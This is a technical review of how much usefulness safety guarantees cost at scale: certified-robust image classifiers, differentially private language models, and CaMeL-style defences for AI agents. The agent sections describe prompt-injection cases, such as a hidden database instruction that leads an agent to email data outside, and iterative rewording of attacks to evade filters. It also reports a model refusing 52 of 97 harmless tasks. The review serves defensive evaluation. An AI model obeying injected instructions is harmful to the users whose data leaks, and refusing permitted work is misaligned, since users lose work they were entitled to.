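A developer can put a stronger model inside the same security software, and the guarantee on the agent still holds. But if the guarantee is built into the model's weights, the developer has to train the larger model under the restriction too, so how much size helps depends on how well restricted training scales. The best evidence on this comes from image classifiers with a limited Lipschitz constant and from language models trained with differential privacy.

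### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

An upper limit on the Lipschitz constant, the most by which a function can magnify a change in its input, is enough to certify a classifier's prediction for a picture. Suppose the right label's score exceeds a wrong label's by a margin of 0.5, and the margin has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. Changing the picture by an ℓ₂ distance of less than 0.25 lowers the margin by less than 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, so the right label still scores higher. The certified radius is the margin divided by the limit on the constant. With several wrong labels, it is the smallest of the radii calculated for each.

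This takes one pass through the network, whereas randomized smoothing needs thousands of noisy copies, and the certificate is deterministic. Finding a good limit on the constant is hard. Developers usually multiply the constants of the layers, which always gives a valid limit because each layer can enlarge a change by at most its constant. But the product can be far too high. Suppose one layer doubles feature A and halves feature B, and the next layer halves A and doubles B. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. Together the layers leave both features unchanged, so the true constant is 1 and the certified radius is only a quarter of what it could be. After 16 such pairs, the product exceeds 4 billion, while the true constant is still 1.

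Orthogonal layers avoid this problem. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing any distances, so its constant is exactly 1, and the product of the constants is also 1 for any number of such layers. No layer stretches a direction that another layer shrinks, so the bound stays tight in deep networks. The layers between the matrices must not enlarge distances either, and taking absolute values, for example, meets this requirement.

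The same limit on amplification explains the loss of accuracy. An ordinary network can amplify a faint difference between a husky and a wolf until it dominates the output. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can't amplify any difference between inputs, so it struggles to separate similar pictures of different classes by a clear margin.

### LipNeXt on ImageNet

Classifiers of this type used to gain little from size. Most had at most 32 million parameters, partly because keeping the matrices orthogonal during training took a lot of computation. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled them to 2 billion parameters with two changes:

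- An ordinary training step adds a small correction to each matrix, which would spoil its orthogonality. LipNeXt instead multiplies the matrix by a small rotation, which a short series approximates with at most five matrix multiplications. Once per pass through the data, the software replaces each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one.
- LipNeXt moves information across the picture by shifting some features one position sideways, up or down, instead of using convolutions (small filters that slide over the picture). Hu and colleagues prove that a filter acting on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it is a plain shift, with or without a change of sign.

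The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent. LiResNet and BRONet are earlier networks of the same type. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt model for each radius.

| Network | Parameters | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
| BRONet, with synthetic pictures | 86 million | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
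| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

At radius 1, the larger LipNeXt more than doubles LiResNet's clean accuracy and certifies 8.2 points more of the pictures. At the smaller radius, the 2-billion-parameter network certifies only half a point more than BRONet trained with synthetic pictures, though BRONet has less than a twentieth of the parameters. Synthetic pictures raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 3.1 points, and LipNeXt was trained without them on ImageNet, so LipNeXt could probably improve further.

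The radius of 36/255 is also tiny. An attacker who spreads the change evenly over an ImageNet picture can alter each colour value by less than a tenth of a step on the 0-to-255 scale.

The best unrestricted classifiers label around 90% of ImageNet pictures correctly, so the 2-billion-parameter network loses about 33 points of clean accuracy at the small radius and 49 at the large one. Some of those classifiers are about the same size as LipNeXt, but their developers trained them on many additional pictures, which accounts for part of the gap. Compared with the ordinary classifier in Lei and colleagues' smoothing tests, which scored 81.35%, the network loses 24 and 40 points. Lei and colleagues' smoothed rRCM-B also certified 45.6% of pictures at radius 1, about twice as many as LipNeXt, so an operator who wants a certificate without the small chance of error that smoothing allows gives up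 much certified accuracy.

### Width, depth and training data

Hu and colleagues trained networks on 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with certificates at radius 1, to separate the effects of width and depth. Their figures are higher than those for all 1,000 classes because distinguishing fewer classes is easier.

| Layers | Width | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
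| 32 | 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 32 | 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 32 | 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| 64 | 2,048 | about 512 million | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| 128 | 2,048 | 1 billion | 47.5% | 26.8% |

Each doubling of the parameter count by widening the model added 2.3 to 3.2 points of clean accuracy and 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of slowing across the five widths tested. Adding depth seems to stop helping, since going from 64 to 128 layers added half a point of clean accuracy and slightly lowered certified accuracy.

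The evidence on depth is weaker than it looks, however, because Hu and colleagues report different figures for what appears to be the same network of 128 layers and width 2,048. In a separate comparison of networks with a billion parameters, they give it 50.1% clean and 28.9% certified accuracy. If these figures are right, the last doubling of depth added 3.1 points of clean accuracy and 2.0 points of certified accuracy, about as much as widening does. With either set of figures, 32 layers is the best depth for a billion parameters.

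On all 1,000 classes, going from 1 to 2 billion parameters added only 0.8 to 1.1 points of clean accuracy and 0.9 to 1.3 points of certified accuracy. A single doubling isn't enough to tell whether this is the start of a plateau or a result of the harder task.

On CIFAR-10, the amount of training data matters more than size. The synthetic pictures here come from a diffusion model.

| Network and training pictures | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
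|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million parameters, real only | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| 256 million, real only | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| 256 million, real and synthetic | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| 512 million, real and synthetic | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

When training uses only real images, quadrupling the network's size raises clean accuracy but lowers certified accuracy at the two larger radii, because the network overfits. Adding synthetic images then raises certified accuracy by 6.0 points at the smallest radius and 11.6 at the largest. Doubling the network's size again adds only 2.5 and 0.9 points at those radii. These results agree with Yang and colleagues' finding that robust networks fail mainly because they generalise poorly. The largest network's accuracy is within 7 points of the 99.5% record for unrestricted classifiers, a much smaller gap than on ImageNet.

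### What differential privacy restricts

In a language model, differential privacy prevents the reliable reproduction of text that appeared only once in the training data. The formal definition compares two training sets, D and D′, that differ in one record. For any set O of possible trained models, (ε, δ)-private training ensures that

P(training on D gives a model in O) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in O) + δ.

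A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee. Google's VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Including a single record in training can therefore raise the probability of any outcome to at most e² (about 7.4) times what it would be without the record, plus δ. Suppose a private letter appears in one record, and training without that record has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a model that can complete the letter from its opening words. With the record, the chance is at most about 7.5 in a billion.

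The guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, rather than whole documents or people. According to Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, the model essentially doesn't know a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that appears in many. The guarantee weakens quickly when text is repeated. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, although documents from most sources appeared fewer than three times. For a text in seven sequences, the factor of 7.4 compounds to about 1.2 million, which is too large to offer any practical protection.

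*VaultGemma* tested its model for copying by giving it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and comparing its next 50 with the original. It found no copying, even when a match could contain up to 10% errors. Every Gemma model trained without a privacy guarantee reproduced some passages.

### One private training step

The usual method, DP-SGD, changes an ordinary training step in two places, clipping and noise:

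1. The software draws a random batch of B sequences.
2. For each sequence separately, it computes the gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each parameter to predict that sequence better.
3. It clips the gradients by shrinking any that are longer than 1 to a length of exactly 1. A gradient of (3, 4), for example, has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8).
4. It averages the clipped gradients and adds random Gaussian noise to every number in the result.
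5. It updates the parameters with this noisy average.

Clipping limits how far one sequence can move the average to 1/B, and the noise hides movements of about that size. VaultGemma's batches contained about 518,000 sequences, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.614/518,000, so one sequence could shift the average by at most 1.6 standard deviations of the noise. An observer also doesn't know which of the 100,000 steps used that sequence. Going by these figures, a typical sequence was used in only about four.

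Averaging over a larger batch reduces the noise in each update, but a larger model increases it, because the noise goes into every parameter. The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the parameter count, while the average clipped gradient never gets longer than 1. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, prove that if a developer scales up the layers by the standard rules and noise dominates the updates, the useful part of each update shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the width.

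### Scaling laws for private training

A developer with a fixed compute budget must therefore choose between a larger model and larger batches. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out the best choice by training versions of BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise. They used the results to predict the loss (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) for other combinations of model size, batch size and number of training steps.

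Private training favours much smaller models. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. Ordinary training works well with about 20 tokens per parameter, while private training with an ε between 1 and 10 usually works well with 1,000 to 100,000.

Extra compute also stops helping at some point. A larger batch dilutes the noise, but it also uses each sequence in more steps, which requires more noise for the same ε. Eventually the two effects nearly cancel out. The table gives McKenna and colleagues' estimates for an ε of 4, with each person contributing one record.

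| People in the data | Compute beyond which gains stop | Best model size | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 4.6 million | 6.65 |
| 1 million | 8.8 × 10¹⁸ | 19 million | 4.62 |
| 10 million | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 49 million | 2.81 |
| 100 million | 4.4 × 10²² | 330 million | 1.66 |
| 1 billion | 1.0 × 10²³ | 330 million | 1.23 |

These saturation points are rough. For 100 million people and an ε of 1, McKenna and colleagues give about 10²⁰ operations in one place and 5.2 × 10²¹ in another. The best model size also stays at 330 million in the last two rows, perhaps because the search had reached the edge of its range.

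All their main runs used batches of 1,024, and their predictions for larger batches assume that only the ratio of noise to batch size matters. When they tested this assumption by varying the batch size at a fixed ratio, it held only partly. Smaller batches sometimes gave a lower loss, which they could not fully explain.

### VaultGemma's scores

VaultGemma is the largest test of these laws so far. Its developers refined the method before training the model, and its final loss was within 1% of their prediction. The table compares its scores with those of Gemma 3 1B, a recent Google model of the same size, and OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Both were trained without a privacy guarantee.

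| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 | Points lost against Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-c, harder science questions | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 11.9 |
| ARC-e, easier science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 | 19.6 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a text continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 | 22.0 |
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 | 9.4 |
| SocialIQA, social situations | 46.2 | 49.3 | – | 3.1 |
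| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 | 6.7 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 | 28.5 |

The average loss of 14 points understates the difference, because a model can score about 25% on ARC-c or HellaSwag by guessing. The loss is largest on TriviaQA, which is consistent with Feldman's argument about rare cases, since many TriviaQA answers probably appear in few training sequences. Google's *vaultgemma-1b* model card lists the gap in usefulness among the model's limitations.

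Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Six years would be closer, since GPT-2 dates from 2019 and VaultGemma from September 2025. GPT-2 is slightly ahead on average (46.2% against 43.1%) on the six benchmarks with scores for both. GPT-2's ARC-c score looks suspiciously high, higher even than Gemma 3's, but GPT-2 still leads by a point without that benchmark.

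Tests of longer answers gave similar results. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had several models write encyclopedia articles and measured the share of claims that the real Wikipedia article supported. Gemma 2 2B is a useful baseline because it was trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma, although it is about twice the size.

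| Topics | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 49.4% | 27.7% |
| Science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 50.3% | 39.1% |
| Random | 22.0% | 26.6% | 28.7% | 17.6% |

VaultGemma scores 5 to 11 points below both Gemma baselines. On science it does no better than GPT-2, even though the science articles date from after GPT-2's training. It clearly beats GPT-2 on AI, but most of those topics are too recent to appear in GPT-2's training data.

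Ramesh and colleagues also measured how often a fact must appear in training for a model to learn it. They trained the smallest GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, for 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At an ε of 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at 13 or below it learned none. These thresholds don't apply to VaultGemma, which evidently learned many facts at an ε of 2, because its far larger batches diluted the noise. But they show how steeply the loss of usefulness can rise for a developer with little data.

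### Work since VaultGemma

No larger privately pretrained language model seems to have appeared by late 2026. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) still uses VaultGemma as its privately pretrained model. Research on better training methods uses smaller models. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026), for instance, tests optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into parameter updates, on a 30-million-parameter language model.

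Wang and colleagues developed rules for tuning private training. The rules adjust clipping and noise so that the balance of signal and noise in each layer is the same in a small model and a large one. This let them choose a learning rate (the size of each update) on a model of 76 million parameters and use it for one of 788 million, which cut the compute for each trial run by 90%. The work doesn't measure or reduce the gap between private and ordinary training, and the models were trained only on a small collection of Shakespeare. The researchers have no rule yet for adding layers, because noise builds up from layer to layer, and they leave open whether one is possible.

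Some developers start with an ordinary pretrained model and make only the fine-tuning private. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (2026), Sinha, who also worked on VaultGemma, presented a workflow for companies that want to do this with their own data. The guarantee then covers the company's data but not the original training text.

Private fine-tuning preserves what a model already knows but teaches it little. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles, including new ones about AI. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of supported claims on those new topics from 32.9% to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning raised it to only 33.8% with an ε of 16, and with an ε of 8 the share was 31.6%, slightly below the original model's.

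### Both losses in the same units

The table compares the losses of LipNeXt and VaultGemma on three scales. The LipNeXt figures for compute and years use the radius of 36/255.

| Measure | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost at similar size | About 33 at radius 36/255, 49 at radius 1 | 14 on average |
| Extra compute for equal quality | Roughly 500 to 5 million times | Roughly 2,600 times |
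| Years behind at release | About 13 | About 6 |

The compute figures are rough. To match the 81.35% of Lei and colleagues' ordinary classifier, LipNeXt would need about 22 more doublings, or 5 million times its present size, if each doubling added 1.1 points as the last one did. At 2.8 points per doubling, the average rate on 400 classes, it would need about nine doublings, or 500 times its present size. Training time per pass doubles with size, so compute would grow by about the same factors.

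VaultGemma's figure is the ratio of the compute it used to what an ordinary model of its size would need. It processed about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, which is 53,000 per parameter instead of the usual 20. The comparison is fair only if an ordinary model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would be about as good as VaultGemma, and VaultGemma's developers don't report training such a model.

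LipNeXt's lag in years is measured from AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning popular for image recognition. AlexNet labelled just under 60% of ImageNet pictures correctly with about 60 million parameters. VaultGemma's lag has grown since its release, because ordinary models have kept improving and no stronger private one seems to have replaced it.

### Whether the gaps close with scale

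LipNeXt's accuracy was still rising at the largest size tested, and unrestricted classifiers have little room left to improve on ImageNet, so the gap between them should narrow as networks grow. The compute needed to narrow it by a given amount is uncertain by a factor of thousands, and Hu and colleagues trained no unrestricted versions of their networks for comparison. Their results also don't show whether robust ImageNet models need the 10 to 100 billion parameters that Bubeck and Sellke speculated about, since their largest network had 2 billion.

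If only compute grows, the gains from training a language model privately level off while ordinary training keeps improving, so the gap widens. If the number of people in the data grows too, strong privacy reduces performance much less. McKenna and colleagues estimate that tightening ε from 64 to 1 raises the lowest achievable loss from 2.82 to 5.89 with a million people, but only from 1.20 to 1.36 with a billion. These figures are for small models, however, and a developer without the privacy restriction would spend the same compute on a larger one. McKenna and colleagues estimate that about 10²³ operations and data from a billion people suit a private model of 1 billion parameters, whereas ordinary scaling laws suggest about 20 billion parameters for similar compute.

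*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) proves that more training steps barely reduce the noise that privacy requires. When a model trains for M steps in one pass through shuffled data, the noise multiplier must be at least 1/√(2 ln M), or a well-informed attacker can often tell whether a given record was in the data. The minimum is 0.21 for 100,000 steps and 0.16 for a billion, compared with the 0.614 used for VaultGemma. This doesn't rule out better private models, because larger batches still dilute the required noise, but larger batches need more data.

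Data is the main obstacle to training larger private models. At VaultGemma's ratio of tokens to parameters, a private model with 100 billion parameters would need 100 times as many tokens and 10,000 times as much compute as VaultGemma. VaultGemma's training already made about four passes over its 13 trillion tokens. Without new text, the larger model would need about 400 passes, and each extra pass requires more noise to keep the same guarantee.

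## The same restriction tested on weaker and stronger models

When the guarantee comes from the software around a model, researchers can keep the restriction fixed, change only the model and see whether less usefulness is lost.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, an October 2026 study, is the most direct test. It examines five models under CaMeL, a system whose planner writes its program before any untrusted data arrives.

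### Teams of agents

The study tested teams in which an orchestrator agent hands out parts of a task to specialised agents. Running CaMeL on each agent separately can let a hidden instruction through. In one test, the user asked the team to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and the applicant database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The instruction never reached the orchestrator's planner, but the planner's program pasted the summary into a message to the notification agent. That agent's planner treated the message as a request from its own user and sent the email.

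A joint protocol closes this gap by splitting each handover into two parts. One is a trusted message containing the next agent's instructions, and the other holds values that came from tools, hidden from that agent's planner. The interpreter rejects any message that contains tool output. Only the joint protocol gives the whole team control-flow integrity, so its results are a better measure of how much usefulness is lost to the guarantee.

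The first benchmark, AssetOpsBench, has questions about industrial equipment, such as which of a chiller's sensors could reveal an overheating compressor. The researchers removed 29 of its 141 tasks because the necessary data didn't exist, and a language model judged the answers to the other 112. The table gives success rates in percent, and its last two columns give each model's protected score as a share of its unprotected score.

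| Model | No protection | Each agent singly | Joint protocol | Share kept, singly | Share kept, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 67.9 | 76% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 94% | 91% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 48.2 | 79% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 | 55.4 | 50.9 | 73% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3 | 20.5 | 26.8 | 32% | 42% |

The second benchmark, MultiAgentDojo, takes AgentDojo's 97 tasks and divides the tools in each suite among two to four specialised agents.

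| Model | No protection | Each agent singly | Joint protocol | Share kept, singly | Share kept, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, all tasks | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 | 78% | 76% |
| Claude Fable 5, 45 tasks without refusals | 91.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 93% | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 | 85% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 | 49% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 | 55% | 35% |
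| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 | 48% | 26% |

### Whether the tax falls as models improve

The researchers conclude that models tend to lose less performance to the restriction as they become more capable. Comparisons between models from the same company support this. On both benchmarks and under both kinds of protection, GPT-5.5 kept a larger share of its performance than GPT-4.1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a larger share than Flash-Lite. Under the joint protocol, the share kept rose from 59% with GPT-4.1 to 91% with GPT-5.5 on AssetOpsBench, and from 32% to 76% on MultiAgentDojo.

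Claude Fable 5 fits the trend less well. It had the highest unprotected score on AssetOpsBench but lost 21.4 points under single protection, compared with 16.9 for GPT-4.1 and 5.4 for GPT-5.5. Without Flash-Lite, a model's unprotected score on AssetOpsBench is hardly related to the share it keeps under single protection. The trend is clearer under the joint protocol, where Fable 5 lost 20.5 points and GPT-4.1 lost 33.0.

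The answer also depends on how one measures the loss. On MultiAgentDojo, Flash-Lite's score fell by only 14.4 points under single protection, about as little as the scores of the two strongest models, but it had solved just 27 tasks without protection and kept fewer than half of them. On AssetOpsBench, Fable 5 looks worst if one counts failures. Its failures rose from 13 to 37 under single protection, the steepest rise of the five models, while GPT-5.5's rose from 14 to 20.

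Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in MultiAgentDojo. The researchers suspect that it associated the benchmark with attacks, so they also report its score on the other 45 tasks, where it had only three fewer successes with single protection. However, Fable 5 solved 67 of the 97 tasks without protection, so it can't have refused 52 in that run. The count may include any task that it refused in at least one of the three settings. If so, excluding those tasks also excludes refusals that occurred only under CaMeL. Across all 97 tasks, Fable 5 had 15 fewer successes with single protection, and the excluded tasks account for 12 of them, so the row for all tasks is the safer guide.

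Most of the failures under CaMeL happened because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. Sometimes a tool's result showed that the task needed another step, which the program didn't include. In several AssetOpsBench runs, a specialised agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones instead, and the orchestrator's program used it without checking.

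These tests ran without security policies, so they measure only the usefulness lost to control-flow integrity. Zhou and colleagues' Slack tests showed that policies reduce usefulness much more, even with strong models.

### Smaller models with policies switched on

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) provides evidence against a simple downward trend. It tested CaMeL, with its policies enabled, on 15 open models of 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. Average success on AgentDojo's harmless tasks fell from 59.4% to 24.9%. The table shows nine of the models.

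| Model | No protection | CaMeL, policies on | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.5 | 10.3 | 7.2 | 59% |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.0 | 19.6 | 13.4 | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.4 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.0 | 29.9 | 36.1 | 45% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 38.1 | 18.6 | 19.5 | 49% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 49.5 | 33.0 | 16.5 | 67% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 81.4 | 53.6 | 27.8 | 66% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.8 | 32.0 | 61.8 | 34% |
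| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 90.7 | 42.3 | 48.4 | 47% |

In the Qwen3 family, each larger model lost more points, and the largest kept the smallest share of its successes. Across all 15 models, the six that scored above 70% without protection together kept about 35% of their successes, while the other nine kept about 50%. A likely reason is that weak models mostly solve easy tasks, which the policies allow, while stronger models also solve tasks that the policies block.

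CaMeL also loses usefulness when models fail to write working programs. With eight of the 15 models, more than 15% of runs ended without a runnable program. Granite-4.2-8B failed in 68% of runs because it returned no code. Within the Gemma 4 family, the share fell from 22.9% to 3.3% as the models got larger, but Xu and colleagues found no significant trend with capability across all 15 models. They had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have made the programs worse. Repairing broken programs also used a lot of compute, and CaMeL averaged 94,000 tokens per run, compared with 28,000 without protection.

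In the paper's own system, CapLite, the model lists the actions it will take before it reads any data, rather than writing a program. Fixed rules then allow an action only if the user's request states every recipient, amount and other sensitive value. CapLite completed 28.1% of the harmless tasks, slightly more than CaMeL, and used 18% as many tokens. On eight of the models, removing the check on sensitive values raised CapLite's success rate by only 5.6 percentage points. With models this small, poor planning therefore seems to lower CapLite's success rate more than the check does.

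### Attacks that strong models already resist

The measured benefit of protection can shrink along with the loss of usefulness. The table shows the percentage of 949 MultiAgentDojo attacks that succeeded in each setting.

| Model | No protection | Each agent singly | Joint protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
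| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The joint protocol reduced the number of tasks GPT-4.1 solved from 76 to 24 and stopped more than 300 attacks that had succeeded without it. It reduced the number GPT-5.5 solved from 84 to 64 but stopped no attacks, because none had succeeded without it. On these figures alone, a developer using GPT-5.5 would have no reason to accept even this smaller loss.

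Flash-Lite's rate is probably low because the model is weak, since a model that completes 28% of its user's tasks will often fail at an attacker's too. Xu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Without protection, 63 of 929 attacks succeeded against Qwen3-1.7B and 278 against Qwen3-32B. Vulnerability to these attacks therefore seems to rise with capability at first, then fall in the strongest models.

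But the attacks in these benchmarks have fixed wording, and real attackers can revise theirs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* warns that GPT-5.5's zero may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark. It cites a large public competition in which adaptive attackers had some success against every frontier model tested.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, had a language model revise each attack over six rounds. One filter blocked every unrevised attack on an agent running GPT-4o mini, but 28.0% of the revised attacks succeeded. Rewording an attack doesn't get it past CaMeL's structural separation as long as CaMeL's policies are correct. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it caused the largest loss of usefulness on four of the five models.

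### Agents that operate a computer

Planning in advance is harder for agents that use a mouse and keyboard, because they normally look at the screen before every action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2026) had a frontier model write the whole plan without seeing the screen. The plan includes branches for situations the model guessed might arise, such as an open cookie banner. As the plan runs, a separate vision model describes the screen, and the plan follows the branch that matches the description. These plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, whereas CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo averaged 52 lines and about 4 branches.

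Foerster and colleagues report that the design improves small open agents by up to 19% and that a strong agent keeps up to 57% of its performance. Both figures depend heavily on the number of attempts and the choice of tasks. The benchmark, OSWorld, has 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs, 30 of which have no automatic check and count as solved by default.

The 19% gain is for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open agent:

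| Setting | Solved, of 339 tasks with a check | Score with the 30 default successes |
|---|---|---|
| No protection, one attempt | 60 (17.7%) | 24.4% |
| Protected, one attempt | 51 (15.0%) | 22.0% |
| Protected, two attempts | 70 (20.6%) | 27.1% |
| Protected, three attempts | 77 (22.7%) | 29.0% |

The reported 19% gain, from 24.4% to 29.0%, compares three attempts by the protected agent with one by the unprotected agent. With one attempt each, protection lowered the number of solved tasks from 60 to 51, a loss of 15%. Counting default successes makes relative differences look smaller. The 19% gain includes them and would be 28% without them, while the 15% loss excludes them and would be 10% with them.

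The protected agent also has a frontier model to plan for it, while the unprotected agent is UI-TARS, a 7-billion-parameter model, working alone. Part of any gain therefore comes from the better planner. A fair baseline would give UI-TARS the same planner and let that planner see the screen, but Foerster and colleagues don't report one.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strong agent, was tested under protection only on the 109 tasks it had already solved in one attempt without protection. Each of the two open agents was also tested on the tasks it had solved earlier. The table gives the number of tasks each agent still solved under protection.

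| Agent | Solved without protection | One attempt | Three attempts | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 (42%) | 35 (58%) | 39 (65%) |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 (29%) | 37 (49%) | 48 (63%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28%) | 57 (52%) | 62 (57%) |

Claude therefore keeps 57% only with five attempts, and 28% with one. Extra attempts help only if someone can tell which one succeeded, and on a real computer a failed attempt may have sent an email or deleted a file.

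Choosing tasks this way makes the loss look larger in one respect, because it ignores tasks that only the protected agent can solve. On the full benchmark, about half of the tasks that the protected UI-TARS solved at the first attempt seem to be ones it had failed without protection. An unprotected agent would also probably fail some of the tasks it had solved if it tried them again. On the other hand, Claude's baseline is low. Foerster and colleagues limited it to 15 steps per task to save money, and it scored 37.7%, compared with a published 58.1% with 50 steps.

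### Planners and token costs

A strong agent loses its advantage under this design because its main remaining job is to describe the screen. Of the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had solved without protection, the protected system solved 39 within five attempts when UI-TARS described the screen, 40 when OpenCUA did and 41 when Claude did.

The choice of planner matters much more. Foerster and colleagues tested nine planners, all released in 2025, on 17 of those tasks, using UI-TARS to read the screen.

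| Planner | Solved in one attempt | Solved within five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 12 |
| Grok-4 | 5 | 10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 | 5 |
| Kimi K2 | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 |

General capability predicts these results poorly. GPT-5.1 solved half as many tasks as GPT-5, which was ahead only after several attempts. Both Gemini models and Claude wrote nearly the same plan each time, so further attempts added little. The weaker planners left out branches for unexpected screens. Seventeen tasks are too few for a firm ranking, but the differences between models suggest that planning without feedback is a separate skill that ordinary benchmarks may not measure.

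On the same 17 tasks, the protected system used 1.88 times as many total tokens as the unprotected agent and about 35 times as many output tokens, because the planner writes long programs. The total cost was $5.40, or about 32 cents per task, and the planner accounted for $3.90 of it. A version based on FIDES, which calls the planner again at every step, used 29.6 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent and cost $76.07. On the 60 UI-TARS tasks, the FIDES version solved 40 within five attempts, one more than the CaMeL version.

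### What better planning can recover

Better planning can remove losses caused by a badly written program, such as code that doesn't run or a missing branch. A good planner could also add a check that returned data match the requested dates. In the computer-use study, with the same vision model, better instructions and a tool for checking guesses raised the number of tasks solved within three attempts from 11 to 35 out of 60.

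Even the strongest planner can't write down a step that appears only in data it isn't allowed to see. Ma and colleagues sort tasks by how much the user's request leaves open. A request to change an address to one given in full leaves nothing open, so a good planner can always handle it. A request to pay the bill in a named file leaves the amount and the payee open. Control-flow integrity alone allows the payment, but a policy that requires a trusted payee blocks it, however good the program is.

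A request to do everything on a to-do list at some web address doesn't even specify which actions to take. The planner would need a branch for every action the list might contain, and whoever controls the page could then choose among them. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 34 of 41 defences can't handle such tasks, in which the user delegates instructions to outside content.

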